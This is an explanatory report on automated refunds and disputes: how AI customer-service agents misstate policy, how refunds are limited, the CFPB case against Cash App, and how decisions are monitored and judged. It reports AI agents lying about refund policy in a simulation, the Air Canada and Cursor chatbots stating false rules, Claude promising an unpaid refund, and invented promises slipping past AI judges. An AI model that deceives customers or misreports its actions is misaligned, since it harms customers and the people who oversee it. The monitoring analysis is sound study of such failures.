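The simulated customer's chance of noticing a lie depended mostly on how much she trusted the agent. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, customers who began with low trust detected 72% of the lies, and those who began with high trust detected 32%. The models lied to both groups about equally often. The customer could look up the true policy at any time, and trust only changed how likely she was to do so. A real customer might have to search a long help page, or might not know that a law overrides the shop's policy. The researchers warn that the simulation doesn't measure human trust, but many people would probably accept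 a polite refusal that cites a rule.

A company choosing a model for its refund desk could run this test on its own policy before customers use the agent. The answers to the neutral question would show whether the model can interpret the rules correctly, and the conversations would show whether it still applies them when a refund costs the company money.

### Air Canada and Cursor

Two well-known cases show how false statements about policy came to light, and how easily they could have stayed hidden.

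Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the journey.

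Moffatt bought two tickets, applied on 17 November, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023, after Moffatt had sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't pay the difference. A year later, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered it to pay C$650.88 plus interest and fees (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The tribunal found that a customer has no reason to check one part of a company's website against another.

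The tribunal also made a small arithmetic mistake. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of $670.88, but two of its sums are off by $10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. Readers can find this error because the decision sets out its figures.

Without the screenshot, Moffatt would have had little evidence of what the chatbot said. Employees said that the airline didn't accept retroactive applications, so most people would probably have concluded that they had misread the chatbot. An auditor who looked only at the refund department would probably have agreed with the refusal too, since Moffatt applied after buying both tickets and the refund form didn't record the conversation in which the chatbot gave the wrong rule. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the case doesn't show whether a language model made up the 90-day rule or an employee wrote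 it.

In April 2025, an AI support bot for Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, told users about a login policy that did not exist. Users had been logged out when they switched between computers, and some wrote to customer support. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes the bot's reply, signed "Sam", which said this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

One user posted the story on Reddit and Hacker News, where other customers said they were cancelling. The company issued a correction about three hours after the Reddit post, according to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*. A fault that arose on slow connections had caused the logouts. The company fixed it, refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labelling AI replies in its email support, according to a report from The Register quoted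 in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

The false policy was believable because many subscription services limit the number of devices, and because it explained exactly what customers had just experienced. eWeek reports that users believed it. It also hid the real fault, because customers who think the logouts are intentional stop reporting them. Cursor's customers were programmers who discuss such problems with each other in public. If a bot gave the same answer to customers of a small hotel chain, each would read it without knowing that others had received it too.

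### Limits on what an agent can pay

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which some of Alibaba's staff supervised an AI's chats. An employee in that role can stop a bad refund, but if nobody is supervising, limits on refunds have to be built into the software.

The most common limit is a ceiling on each refund, like the one in Amazon's customer service agent. It prevents a single very large payment but doesn't limit the total, because the agent can make any number of payments below it. Suppose a shop sets a ceiling of €100 and receives 2,000 claims a day for €40 each, of which 800 are valid. If the agent misreads a new policy and approves every claim for a day, it pays €80,000, including €48,000 for the 1,200 invalid claims, without any refund exceeding the ceiling.

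A daily limit does cap the total. On an ordinary day the shop pays €32,000, so it might set the limit at €45,000 to allow for busy days. The agent then stops after 1,125 refunds. The shop can stop it much sooner by watching the approval rate, which is normally 40%. Suppose the software counts approvals in blocks of 100 claims and pauses the agent at the 56th approval in a block. If the fault begins at the start of a block, the losses are:

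| Limits in place | Invalid refunds paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| €100 per refund | 1,200 | €48,000 |
| The same, and €45,000 per day | 675 | €27,000 |
| The same, and a pause at 56 approvals in 100 claims | about 34 | about €1,350 |

With an approval rate of 40%, chance alone would trigger the pause about once every two months, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. The pause is much worse at catching small faults. If the agent wrongly approves three more claims in every hundred, the shop loses €2,400 a day, and the fault could easily go uncaught for a week.

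Approvals can also jump for a good reason, such as a faulty batch of headphones. Employees should therefore handle the paused claims instead of the system refusing them automatically, and the shop needs enough staff to do this. On a marketplace, each seller needs a daily limit too. Otherwise one small seller could bear most of a loss that looks moderate for the platform.

These ceilings limit the size of a loss, but the payment system can also prevent many wrong refunds by checking eligibility itself. The agent may misapply an instruction such as "refund only within 30 days of delivery", or a customer may persuade the agent to ignore it, as Anthropic's employees did when they got discount codes from Claude. The payment system doesn't receive the customer's arguments. It can look up the order and reject any refund that is late, exceeds the price paid, repeats an earlier refund or goes to a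 different card.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article from a Syracuse University law journal, describes a shop whose chatbot had no authority to give discounts but produced a code for 80% off. The ordering system rejected the code, but the customer paid a deposit on a large order and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Rejecting the code protected the shop's money, but it couldn't prevent the false promise or the customer's disappointment.

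A check in the payment system can enforce a bad rule. If a programmer sets a 30-day limit for every claim, the system will reject later claims for faulty goods even when customers have a legal right to make them, and the agent can't help those customers even if it interprets the law correctly. The system also can't check whether the headphones were the wrong model, which still depends on the photograph and whoever judges it.

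All of these limits protect the company from paying too much. To protect customers from wrongful refusals, the shop can apply the same pause when the approval rate falls, for example when the agent approves fewer than 25 claims in 100. It can also let the agent approve claims on its own but require an employee to confirm any refusal that rests on a judgment about evidence. In the example, employees would have to review up to 1,200 refusals a day, which would take 60 hours at three minutes each, so a shop might start with the larger claims.

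False promises need a different safeguard because the harm begins when the agent replies. The shop can have the payment system fill in the amount and date, so that the agent can't tell a customer that €80 is on its way unless the system has approved €80. It can also compare the refunds promised in chats with those paid, which would have exposed the $3.50 that Claude promised and never sent in Vending-Bench 2. Neither measure would have stopped the Air Canada chatbot, which misstated a general rule without promising a particular sum. To catch that error, the airline would have had to ask its chatbot common questions and compare the answers with the policy page.

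## Disputes and appeals: cases closed without being investigated

Air Canada learned from a customer, Jake Moffatt, that its chatbot had misstated a rule. He had a screenshot and argued with the airline for months. Firms depend on customers like him more than they might think, because their records don't show which refunds were wrongly refused. A dispute is often how a firm first learns of a mistake, as well as the customer's way to get her money back.

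If a firm automates disputes mainly for speed, one program can wrongly refuse a claim and another can close the complaint about it without an investigation. The customer then loses money, and the firm does not learn of the mistake.

### The deadlines for a disputed payment

When a thief takes money from an American's bank account or payment app, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and a rule called Regulation E govern what the firm must do about it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency for consumer finance, applied them to Block, the company behind the payment app Cash App. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) gives these deadlines:

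| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The customer reports the error | 60 days after the firm sends the first statement that shows it |
| The firm investigates and decides | 10 business days after her report |
| If it needs longer, the firm credits her with the disputed sum | The same 10 business days |
| The firm finishes a longer investigation | 45 days |
| The firm corrects an error it has found | 1 business day after finding it |
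| The firm tells her the result | 3 business days after finishing |

The customer can report the error by phone or in writing. She has to identify herself and her account and say why she thinks there is an error. The firm must then start investigating promptly, and can't wait for her to send more information. If it decides against her, it has to explain why in writing and tell her that she can ask for the documents it relied on.

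A customer who only asks whether a payment went through hasn't reported an error, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*. Software that sorts messages therefore has to distinguish "Did this payment go through?" from "I didn't make this payment", because only the second starts the deadline for investigating.

The temporary refund, or *provisional credit*, shifts the financial burden of a delay from the customer to the firm. If a thief takes $400 and there is no credit, a slow investigation costs the firm nothing, while the customer may be unable to pay her rent. With the credit, she has the $400 and the firm has a reason to finish. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that bank examiners have found institutions that took more than 10 business days to investigate and paid the credit late or not at all.

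### How Cash App handled reports of theft

Cash App lets people send each other money, keep a balance and spend it with a prepaid card. It had more than 56 million accounts when the CFPB announced its order against Block, the app's owner, in January 2025. Block agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, so what follows is the agency's account, which no court has tested.

Until February 2021, Cash App customers who called the number on the back of their card reached a recording that sent them back to the app. Many searched online for another number and found fake ones that thieves had posted. Some who called these numbers installed software that let the thieves control their phones and empty their accounts. Reporting fraud was even harder for people whose stolen identities had been used to open accounts. They had to write a letter, contact the company on social media or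 open a Cash App account themselves. Block could have used their reports to identify fraudulent accounts.

Customers who reported a theft through the app received automatic template messages, which Block called macros:

| Template | Message to the customer | What happened to the case |
|---|---|---|
| "Need more information" | Questions such as whether she had contacted the merchant | If she didn't answer, Block didn't start or didn't finish an investigation |
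| "Pushback" | Block could do nothing more | Block closed the case without dealing with the problem, and she had to open a new one and repeat the facts |
| "Inquiry" | Was the problem still unresolved? | The case left the queue, although nobody had worked on it |

Block sent the inquiry template in bulk to clear old cases. Customers who gave up made the figures look better, as they did with the containment rate.

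Block also told some customers to raise the dispute with the merchant, and warned others that not getting a police report might weaken their claim. It rejected reports made more than 60 days after the payment, although the law generally counts the 60 days from the statement.

Even when Block looked at a claim, it sometimes refused it because of a single signal, such as the payment coming from a device regularly used with the account, or the customer having paid the same recipient before. Both signals are informative, but a payment also comes from a known device when a thief has stolen the customer's phone or controls it remotely.

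A reasonable fraud signal can perform badly when used on its own. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputed payments, 800 are real thefts and 200 are false claims. The payment came from a known device in 95% of the false claims but only 30% of the thefts. A firm that refuses every claim with this signal rejects 190 false claims and 240 real ones, so 56% of its refusals are wrong even though the signal is about three times as common among false claims.

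Block's investigations often took longer than 10 business days. On at least 153,866 delayed claims about unauthorised card payments, it did not pay the provisional credit it owed. It also had a policy of paying no provisional credit for account takeovers or transfers between users.

Block introduced an appeals process for frozen accounts in about 2021 but didn't tell affected customers about it. When a customer appealed and won, Block regularly took weeks to unfreeze the account. Automated locks on suspicious transactions often shut innocent users out for weeks, according to the California Attorney General's *Consumers Were Left High and Dry* (2026). A firm that counts an appeal as settled on the day it decides would leave out the time between that decision and the unfreezing of the account.

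Block first formally audited Cash App's fraud strategy at the end of 2020, about seven years after launching the app. The audit concluded that the company needed a governance model to make its approach to fraud consistent. Block had meanwhile described its fraud detection technology as "cutting edge" in its terms of service, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $45 Million from Block for Enabling Fraud* (2026).

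### Chargebacks that nobody assessed

Many Cash App users pay from a linked bank account. For most of the period from 2017 to 2022, Block told those who reported an unauthorised transfer to another user to ask their bank for a chargeback. Regulation E required Block to investigate these reports itself. What happened instead went like this:

1. The customer reports the theft to Block, which sends her to her bank.
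2. The bank files a chargeback against Block.
3. Block challenges the chargeback without checking whether the transfer was unauthorised.
4. The bank either drops the claim, and Block keeps the money, or files it again, and Block nearly always pays.

From 2019 to at least 2023, Block challenged at least 75% of the chargebacks on transfers between users without assessing them. Block acknowledged in an internal document from August 2020 that it made "few distinctions about the nature of the payment".

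Block tracked the share of chargebacks it didn't end up paying, which it called the "win rate". Between 2019 and 2022, this rate was between 25% and 36%. Block challenged at least 75 of every 100 chargebacks and avoided paying at most 36, so it challenged roughly 39 or more that it still ended up paying.

Because Block conceded nearly every time a bank refiled a claim, its win rate mainly measured how often banks gave up. Refiling takes time and money, so banks presumably dropped small claims more readily than large ones. Some of the dropped claims may well have been false, but Block couldn't have known how many because it hadn't investigated them. A manager who saw the win rate rise from 25% to 36% might have thought the company was getting better at spotting dishonest customers.

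### The orders against Block, and what carries over to AI

The CFPB ordered Block to pay customers between $75 million and $120 million, and to pay a $55 million penalty. The first cheques went out on 8 June 2026, according to Claim Depot's *Cash App parent Block paying out $175 million in CFPB settlement*. The payments cover cases going back to July 2019, so some customers had waited nearly seven years.

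In July 2026, Block agreed to pay another $45 million to 46 states. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Stipulated General Judgment and Money Award* (2026), which contains the terms, requires Block to offer a human on the phone for at least 13.5 hours a day and in live chat for at least 18. The CFPB had asked for 12 hours of phone support and the same 18 hours of chat. The states' minimum hours expire after five years.

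The states' terms on frozen accounts are vaguer than the federal ones. The CFPB's order gives Block 24 hours to explain a restriction and 10 business days to decide an appeal, while the states ask for prompt notice and "reasonable timelines". The states added a safeguard for the compensation because the federal government had cancelled some of the CFPB's other settlements. If Block hasn't paid customers at least $75 million under the federal order by January 2030, it must do so under the states' judgment.

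Block denies wrongdoing in the settlement. It told Payments Dive that this was a "legacy matter" and that it had since invested significantly in customer service, consumer protection and compliance.

Little of what the CFPB described was AI. The templates were fixed texts, the device check was a simple rule, and challenging nearly every chargeback was a business policy simple enough to run from a spreadsheet. An AI agent could improve on this, because it can read the customer's story and compare it with the account's history, devices and locations within minutes. That would remove much of the expense that tempts companies to skip investigations.

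But the incentive to close cases would remain. An agent whose instructions reward closing cases could investigate as little as Block did when it sent templates, while writing each customer a polite, specific reply. An auditor can find thousands of copies of one template with a simple search. Individually worded refusals are harder to spot, so the auditor would have to check which records the agent opened before it refused.

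### Why appeal figures mislead

The CFPB's order requires Block to regularly compare its customer service with the complaints it receives. This should catch problems that people complain about, but most people who receive a wrong decision may never complain.

A hypothetical platform refuses 100,000 claims a year, 10,000 of them wrongly. Of the customers it wrongly refused, 10% appeal, and 1% of the others do. Reviewers grant 80% of the valid appeals and none of the invalid ones.

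| | Wrongly refused | Correctly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| Successful appeals | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The true error rate among the platform's refusals is 10%. The *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse, is 800 out of 1,900, or 42%, so a critic who quoted it as evidence that nearly half of all refusals are wrong would overstate the error rate. The platform could understate it by replying that only 0.8% of its refusals led to a successful appeal.

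The 0.8% is the product of three numbers:

error rate × share of wrongly refused customers who appeal × share of valid appeals that succeed

If 10% of a platform's refusals are wrong, 10% of wrongly refused customers appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed, then appeals correct 0.8% of all refusals (10% × 10% × 80%). The figure would also be 0.8% if only 1% of refusals were wrong and every wrongly refused customer appealed, with the same success rate. The platform's appeal records contain the 0.8% but not the three rates behind it, so they can't show which case applies.

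Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In each of the last three rows below, the number of successful appeals has halved:

| | Appeals | Successful appeals | Overturn rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,900 | 800 | 42% | 10% |
| The platform hides the appeals page, and half as many people appeal | 950 | 400 | 42% | 10% |
| Hurried reviewers grant only 40% of valid appeals | 1,900 | 400 | 21% | 10% |
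| The software makes half as many wrong refusals | 1,450 | 400 | 28% | 5% |

Only the last change is an improvement, yet the hurried reviewers produce the lowest overturn rate. A platform that rewards managers for lowering it gives them a reason to make appeals less effective. To learn its error rate, the platform has to investigate some refusals that nobody appealed. Investigating a random 400 of the 100,000 would give an estimate of the error rate accurate to about three percentage points, provided the investigators decide those cases correctly.

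### Learning from a second reviewer

Some platforms have a second employee re-examine appeals that the first rejected. Cases where the two disagree are useful because they include both a mistake and the reason someone considered it one. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes an AI system that learns from these disagreements. Two of the three authors work at Amazon, and the appeals come from sellers that a large shopping platform had restricted for suspected violations.

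In one case, a customer complained about food that was three months past its date. The seller went through three stages of appeal over 107 days. It supplied purchase orders and stock records, and reviewers contacted the supplier and confirmed how the warehouse stored the food. They found one faulty item in 4,523 sales and decided in the seller's favour.

The system uses a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to turn such files into a record of how each reviewer reasoned. The record lists the evidence, the checks the reviewer made, what each check implied and the decision. Where the reviewers disagreed, it links the first reviewer's reason to the second reviewer's answer. For a new appeal, the system finds 20 similar cases, narrows them to about five, and lists the checks that second reviewers made in those. It then searches the new file for the evidence each check needs. If the evidence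 for a critical check is missing, the system requests it. Otherwise it recommends reinstating or refusing the seller.

Du and colleagues used more than 260 appeals in all, from which they held back 27 recent ones as a test:

| Method | Agreement with the second reviewer |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 70.8% |
| Language model that can ask for more information | 87.5% |
| Language model that reads similar past cases | 63.0% |
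| Full system | 95.8% |

The test is too small to support firm conclusions. Second reviewers had sided with the seller in 19 of the 27 cases, so a program that reinstated everyone would have scored 70%, about the same as the language model alone. The percentages also seem to come from different sets of cases. Scores of 70.8%, 87.5% and 95.8% match 17, 21 and 23 right answers out of 24, but 63.0% matches 17 out of 27. If so, the language model got 17 cases right both with and without past cases to read, and the apparent harm from reading them may only reflect the different totals.

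The live results are stronger. The system began handling real appeals on 17 January 2026 and agreed with the second reviewer in 132 of the first 136 cases, or 97.1% (the paper also gives 96.3%). The second reviewers reinstated 48 of the 136 sellers, so they judged the first reviewer wrong in more than a third of the cases. The system recommended reinstating 47 of those 48 sellers and none of the sellers the second reviewers didn't reinstate.

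Du and colleagues attribute the four disagreements to information that reviewers had and the system didn't, such as the results of checking warehouse shelves. They say the system was right to ask for more information. Their own counts suggest it did so in only three of the four cases. In the fourth, the system refused a seller whom the second reviewer reinstated, which is the kind of mistake an appeal should correct.

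All of these figures measure agreement with the second reviewer, who can also be wrong. If second reviewers decide 90% of cases correctly and the system agrees with them 97% of the time, the system could be right in 87% to 93% of cases. The system would also learn the reviewers' mistakes, and each mistake it repeated would raise its agreement rate.

In the 27 test cases Du and colleagues report, successful appeals involved an average of 4.9 checks and the others 2.0. They conclude that a successful appeal requires a deeper investigation. But some sellers may have lost because the reviewer stopped after two checks, and a system that learned from those cases would learn to stop there too. A platform could test this by giving a random sample of refused appeals to a third reviewer who doesn't know what the first two reviewers decided.

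The list of checks could still help with customers' disputes, because a system that had to name the checks behind each refusal would have trouble rejecting a theft report just because the payment came from a known device. The requests for information would need care, though, since Block also asked customers for more information and left their cases unfinished when they didn't reply. In the US, the firm would have to keep investigating an unauthorised payment while it waited for the answer.

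### Customers who make false claims

Firms have reason to be wary, because some customers dispute payments they made themselves. PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) reported in December on a survey in which false claims made up 4.5% of the money involved in fraud, about double their share a year earlier. Scams made up 22.4%, according to PYMNTS's *Scams Capture 22.4% of Fraud Dollars as Banks Adjust Defenses* (2026).

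The 4.5% is a share of fraud losses, not of disputes, so it doesn't show how likely a customer with a dispute is to be lying. The share could also rise because other kinds of fraud fell. It also depends on how firms decide which claims are false. A firm that trusts the known-device signal would count the claims of the 240 theft victims in the earlier example as false.

Provisional credit makes false claims more attractive, because a dishonest customer may be able to spend the money before the investigation ends. US law doesn't require the firm to refund a payment that the customer made herself or arranged with an accomplice, since that isn't an unauthorised transfer. But the firm has to investigate to establish that she was involved.

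Investigations cost money too, and for small sums a firm can save it by paying. If an investigation costs $20 and one claim in ten is false, paying a $60 claim without any investigation loses $6 on average. The investigation becomes worthwhile when

share of false claims × amount claimed > cost of the investigation

which here means above $200. Paying smaller claims at once would be as fast as sending a template, and honest customers would get their money.

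Paying small claims automatically would also attract dishonest claims, as Chinese merchants say happened with small automatic refunds. If the share of false claims rose to one in three, the firm should investigate every claim above $60. A firm that pays small claims automatically therefore has to keep investigating a few of them at random, or it won't notice an increase in false claims.

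## Monitoring and auditing automated decisions

In an *audit*, somebody takes a sample of finished cases, such as a few small claims chosen at random, and decides each one afresh. *Monitoring* is a continuous check of all cases, mostly by software, for signs that something has gone wrong. Monitoring can catch a large fault within minutes but often can't establish whether a particular decision was right. An audit can establish this, but only for the sampled cases, and often weeks later.

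The CMA advises firms to check regularly that their AI agents deliver correct results and to fix faults quickly, especially where an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable people, according to *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The methods for doing this are less settled. The US standards agency NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the research on monitoring AI systems in use, and it reports repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

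### What to record

A firm can check only what it has recorded. For an automated refund, a useful log contains roughly this:

| What the firm records | What it can find out later |
|---|---|
| Case number, time and amount | Which customers a fault affected |
| Version of the model, its instructions and the rules | Whether the errors began with an update |
| Each record the agent opened, as it stood at the time | Whether the agent looked up the delivery date before it refused |
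| The score and the threshold, if there were any | Whether another threshold would have changed the result |
| The action, and the payment system's response | Whether the money went out |
| The full reply | Whether the agent promised something nobody had approved |
| Any later appeal, chargeback or second contact | Whether the decision was probably wrong |

Suppose a firm edits its agent's instructions at two o'clock and refusals jump at three. If the log shows which version of the instructions the agent used for each decision, an engineer can list every customer the new instructions affected and reopen those cases. The firm also needs a copy of the records as they stood when the agent made each decision. A parcel in transit on Monday may be marked as delivered by Wednesday, and an auditor who sees only the later entry may think a correct decision was wrong.

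The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping, since it showed how Claude came to withhold $3.50 in Vending-Bench 2. But a model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its decision, so they can't replace a record of what it opened and did. The firm has to keep the log for longer than the slowest outcome takes to arrive, which can take months for a chargeback. Because the log holds a lot of personal information, the firm also has to limit who can read it and eventually delete it.

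### Alarms and drift

If a shop handles 2,000 refund claims a day and normally approves 40% of them, the number it approves will vary around 800 from day to day. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the daily approval rate, a measure of its usual variation, is √(0.4 × 0.6/2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. An alarm set three standard deviations from normal goes off when the rate is below 36.7% or above 43.3%, which happens by chance about once a year.

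If an agent wrongly approves three more claims in every hundred, the approval rate rises to 43%. The rule that pauses the agent at 56 approvals in a block of 100 could easily miss this for a week. The daily alarm has about a 40% chance of catching it on any given day and a 97% chance within a week. On weekly totals, the limits are only 1.2 percentage points from the normal rate, so a three-point rise would stand out clearly. Small faults are easier to detect over long periods, so short periods are better suited to large faults that need stopping at once.

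Each extra alarm adds more false alarms. A shop that watches 50 such figures will get about one false alarm a week, and probably more, because real claims aren't independent. They rise after a sale and cluster when a courier loses a van full of parcels. Employees will learn to ignore the alarms unless the shop allows for this, which it can do by comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks and by basing the limits on past variation.

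An alarm that compares each day with the day before can miss *drift*, a gradual change in customers, fraud or the system itself. If the approval rate rises by 0.1 points a day, no single day looks unusual, but after two months the rate is six points higher. An alarm that compares each day with a fixed reference of 40% would go off after about a month. The reference can become outdated for good reasons, such as when the shop starts selling shoes, which people often return. Somebody then has to decide whether the new rate is acceptable and write down why.

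Chargebacks can take months to arrive, so a firm can also monitor incoming payments for early signs of fraud. Suppose the share of payments that score 75 or more on a fraud check doubles from 0.6% to 1.2% in a week. Thieves may have started targeting the shop, or the shop may have started advertising abroad, making more honest customers look unusual. The firm can't tell which from the scores alone, but it can have analysts examine some of the blocked payments that day.

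### When the average stays flat

An overall rate can stay the same while the system starts to treat one group badly. Suppose a shop updates its agent, and the new version misreads some claims in languages other than English and is slightly too generous to everyone else:

| Language of the claim | Claims per week | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 5,400 (60%) | 5,580 (62%) |
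| Other languages | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 420 (42%) |
| All | 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) | 6,000 (60%) |

The shop approves 180 fewer claims in other languages each week, but an alarm on the overall approval rate will never go off. A separate alarm for those claims would go off immediately, because an 18-point fall is nearly 12 standard deviations for a group of 1,000.

A fall in a small group's approval rate takes longer to detect. If only 30 people a week write in Polish, chance can move their approval rate by up to 27 points either way before it crosses the limit, so the shop would have to combine about a month's claims to notice the same fall. The shop also has to choose in advance which groups to compare, because a fault that affects only gift orders from new customers may not show up in a report by language.

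Comparing approval rates between groups doesn't show whether decisions are correct. The rates may differ because a larger share of one group's claims is invalid, and they may be equal even when many decisions are wrong. For example, an agent that wrongly refuses 50 claims a day and wrongly approves 50 others has the same approval rate as one that makes no errors.

### AI judges that check every case

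A second language model, called a judge, can read each case and decide whether the agent handled it properly. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how much mishandling judges catch, using a simulated refund desk where the right answer was always known.

The desk's written procedure required the agent to check the customer's identity, find the order and the policy that applied to it, and confirm a refund was due. The agent then had to pay exactly the authorised sum or pass the case on, and its reply could include only what the records supported. A fixed script followed this procedure perfectly in 100 cases, producing the clean runs. A program then produced 300 faulty runs, each by copying a clean run and changing one thing.

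The main comparison used the same small model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, as two judges. One saw only the customer's request and the final reply. The other saw every step and had instructions to check each against the procedure.

| Inserted fault (50 of each) | Does the reply change? | Flagged by the reply-only judge | Flagged by the step-by-step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order twice and never reads the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
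| Asks for the policy of a product that doesn't exist | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops early and promises to get back to the customer | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (100 clean runs) | – | 33% | 0% |

The first two faults in the table are always silent, because the customer still gets the right refund. A skipped eligibility check is also silent when the full price was due anyway.

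A judge that sees only the reply cannot detect faults that leave the reply unchanged, although it flagged three-quarters of the overpayments. The replies in those runs were identical to the replies in the matching clean runs. Mohammadi subtracts the rate at which a judge flags the clean runs from the rate at which it flags the faulty ones, and the difference is exactly zero for all four faults that leave the reply unchanged. The judge happened to flag many replies that granted a refund, including 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean replies in cases where the deadline had passed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Overpayment faults could occur only where a refund was due, so their detection rates appeared high.

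When the fault was an invented promise, the reply-only judge flagged 50% of the faulty runs and 34% of the matching runs without the fault, a difference of 16 points. Across all six faults, the difference was also 16 points for the reply-only judge, compared with 83 points for the step-by-step judge.

#### How many flags are right

In the experiment three runs in four were faulty, far more than in any working refund desk. Suppose the true figure is 5%. The share of a judge's flags that are right, its *precision*, is then

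0.05 × *d* / (0.05 × *d* + 0.95 × *a*)

where *d* is the share of faults it flags and *a* the share of clean cases it flags. In 10,000 cases, 500 of them faulty, this gives:

| Judge | Faults flagged | Clean cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 307 | 3,135 | 9% |
| Step by step, no false alarms | 428 | 0 | 100% |
| Step by step, false alarms at 3.6% | 428 | about 340 | about 55% |

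An employee who followed up the reply-only judge's flags would find a real fault in one case out of 11, not much better than the one in 20 she would find by picking cases at random. The last row is included because a judge that raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, nearly half its flags would be wrong. The table assumes that all six faults are equally common, which they won't be in a real shop.

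#### What the better judge missed

The step-by-step judge caught only nine of the 50 invented promises. The program had used four different sentences for these promises. The judge flagged one of them, about a €10 voucher, all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs combined. In one case, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, though no record mentioned one. The judge found all six steps in order and approved the run with a stated confidence of 92%. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, its reasoning mentioned the invented content and accepted it. Air Canada and Cursor lost their customers' trust through false statements like these, so a shop shouldn't assume that a judge which reads everything has compared the reply with the records.

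Mohammadi also tested separately the effects of what a judge model is shown and what it is told to check. A model shown every step but told to judge only the reply still caught every refund made without a check or for the wrong amount, but it caught only 32 of the 50 requests for a non-existent product and 6 of the 50 redundant lookups. Telling a model to check each step did not improve its performance when it was shown only the reply.

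None of three alternatives did better than asking the larger model once. Eight fixed rules needed almost no computation and caught every fault of four types, but they missed all the redundant lookups and invented promises. A smaller model caught 99% of faults, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all the clean ones, so its flags didn't help separate faulty runs from clean ones. Asking the larger model three times and taking the majority verdict increased the time per run from about 10 to 30 seconds, with no measurable gain. At 10 seconds each, checking a million cases a day would keep about 120 such workstations busy.

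Judges also drift. Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge two months later with the same model and prompt but newer software. It flagged 23 of the clean runs instead of 33, and its apparent detection rate for faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. A manager who watched the number of flags would have concluded that the agent had improved.

Both models date from 2024, and a current one might well spot the invented promises. But a reply-only judge using a better model would still miss faults that don't appear in the reply, unless it could look up the records. A more serious limitation is that the faults were artificial. In 60 further cases, the 14-billion-parameter model acted as the agent, and 13 runs broke the rules or ended wrongly, all because the agent stopped too early. The step-by-step judge caught six of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 inserted early stops in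 the same series of tests. The seven it missed ended with a reply that read as if the matter were settled, a kind of fault the program had never inserted.

### Faults that simple rules can find

Some failures need no judge at all. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, had 18 models run online stores for a simulated year, five times each. The agents bought stock from suppliers, about a quarter of them fraudulent, and tried to turn ¥100,000 into as much money as possible. The researchers wrote ten mechanical rules for recurring failures and applied them to all 90 runs. Five of the rules were:

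| What the rule looks for | Runs (of 90) | Models (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| The same catalogue or supplier search twice | 76 | 18 |
| An honest supplier's opening price accepted without bargaining | 58 | 15 |
| The same item ordered again from a fraudulent supplier | 38 | 16 |
| Orders cancelled in the first two weeks because nobody shipped them | 21 | 12 |
| An overdrawn bank account while enough sales revenue sat in another account | 10 | 6 |

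Every model broke at least five of the ten rules, and those that broke fewer did not end up with more money. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most by far, ending with ¥1.43 million on average, but it ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. About 18% of its purchasing money went to suppliers that cheated it, though its owner would still have seen an excellent year in the accounts.

A simple rule may be enough to catch an error that an agent misses. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen and the supplier confirmed the order, but only 103 packs arrived six days later. No message showed both numbers, and the agent never compared them. A program that subtracted the quantity delivered from the quantity ordered would have found the shortfall immediately.

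Such rules are less effective when outcomes arrive late. In the same run, the agent checked for returns before it reordered smartphones and correctly found none. But it had sold only four of the first 12, and returns took three to seven days to arrive. Ten days later, half of the phones it had sold from that batch were being returned. A rule based on the return rate would have detected the problem just as late.

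The simulation's designers know which suppliers are fraudulent. A real shop doesn't know this in advance, though it can detect repeated searches and overdrafts from its own log. A formula generated all purchases and returns in the simulation, so the agent could not wrongly refuse a customer. The results therefore concern how carefully an agent handles money, not how it treats customers. Fan and colleagues include members of Alibaba's Qwen team, whose own model ranked first among the open-weight models, but the rules can be applied to any model.

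### How many cases to audit

An audit finds errors that nobody has written a rule for. Let *r* be the share of decisions that are wrong, and suppose an auditor checks *n* of them at random. Each one is right with probability 1 − *r*, so the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one error is

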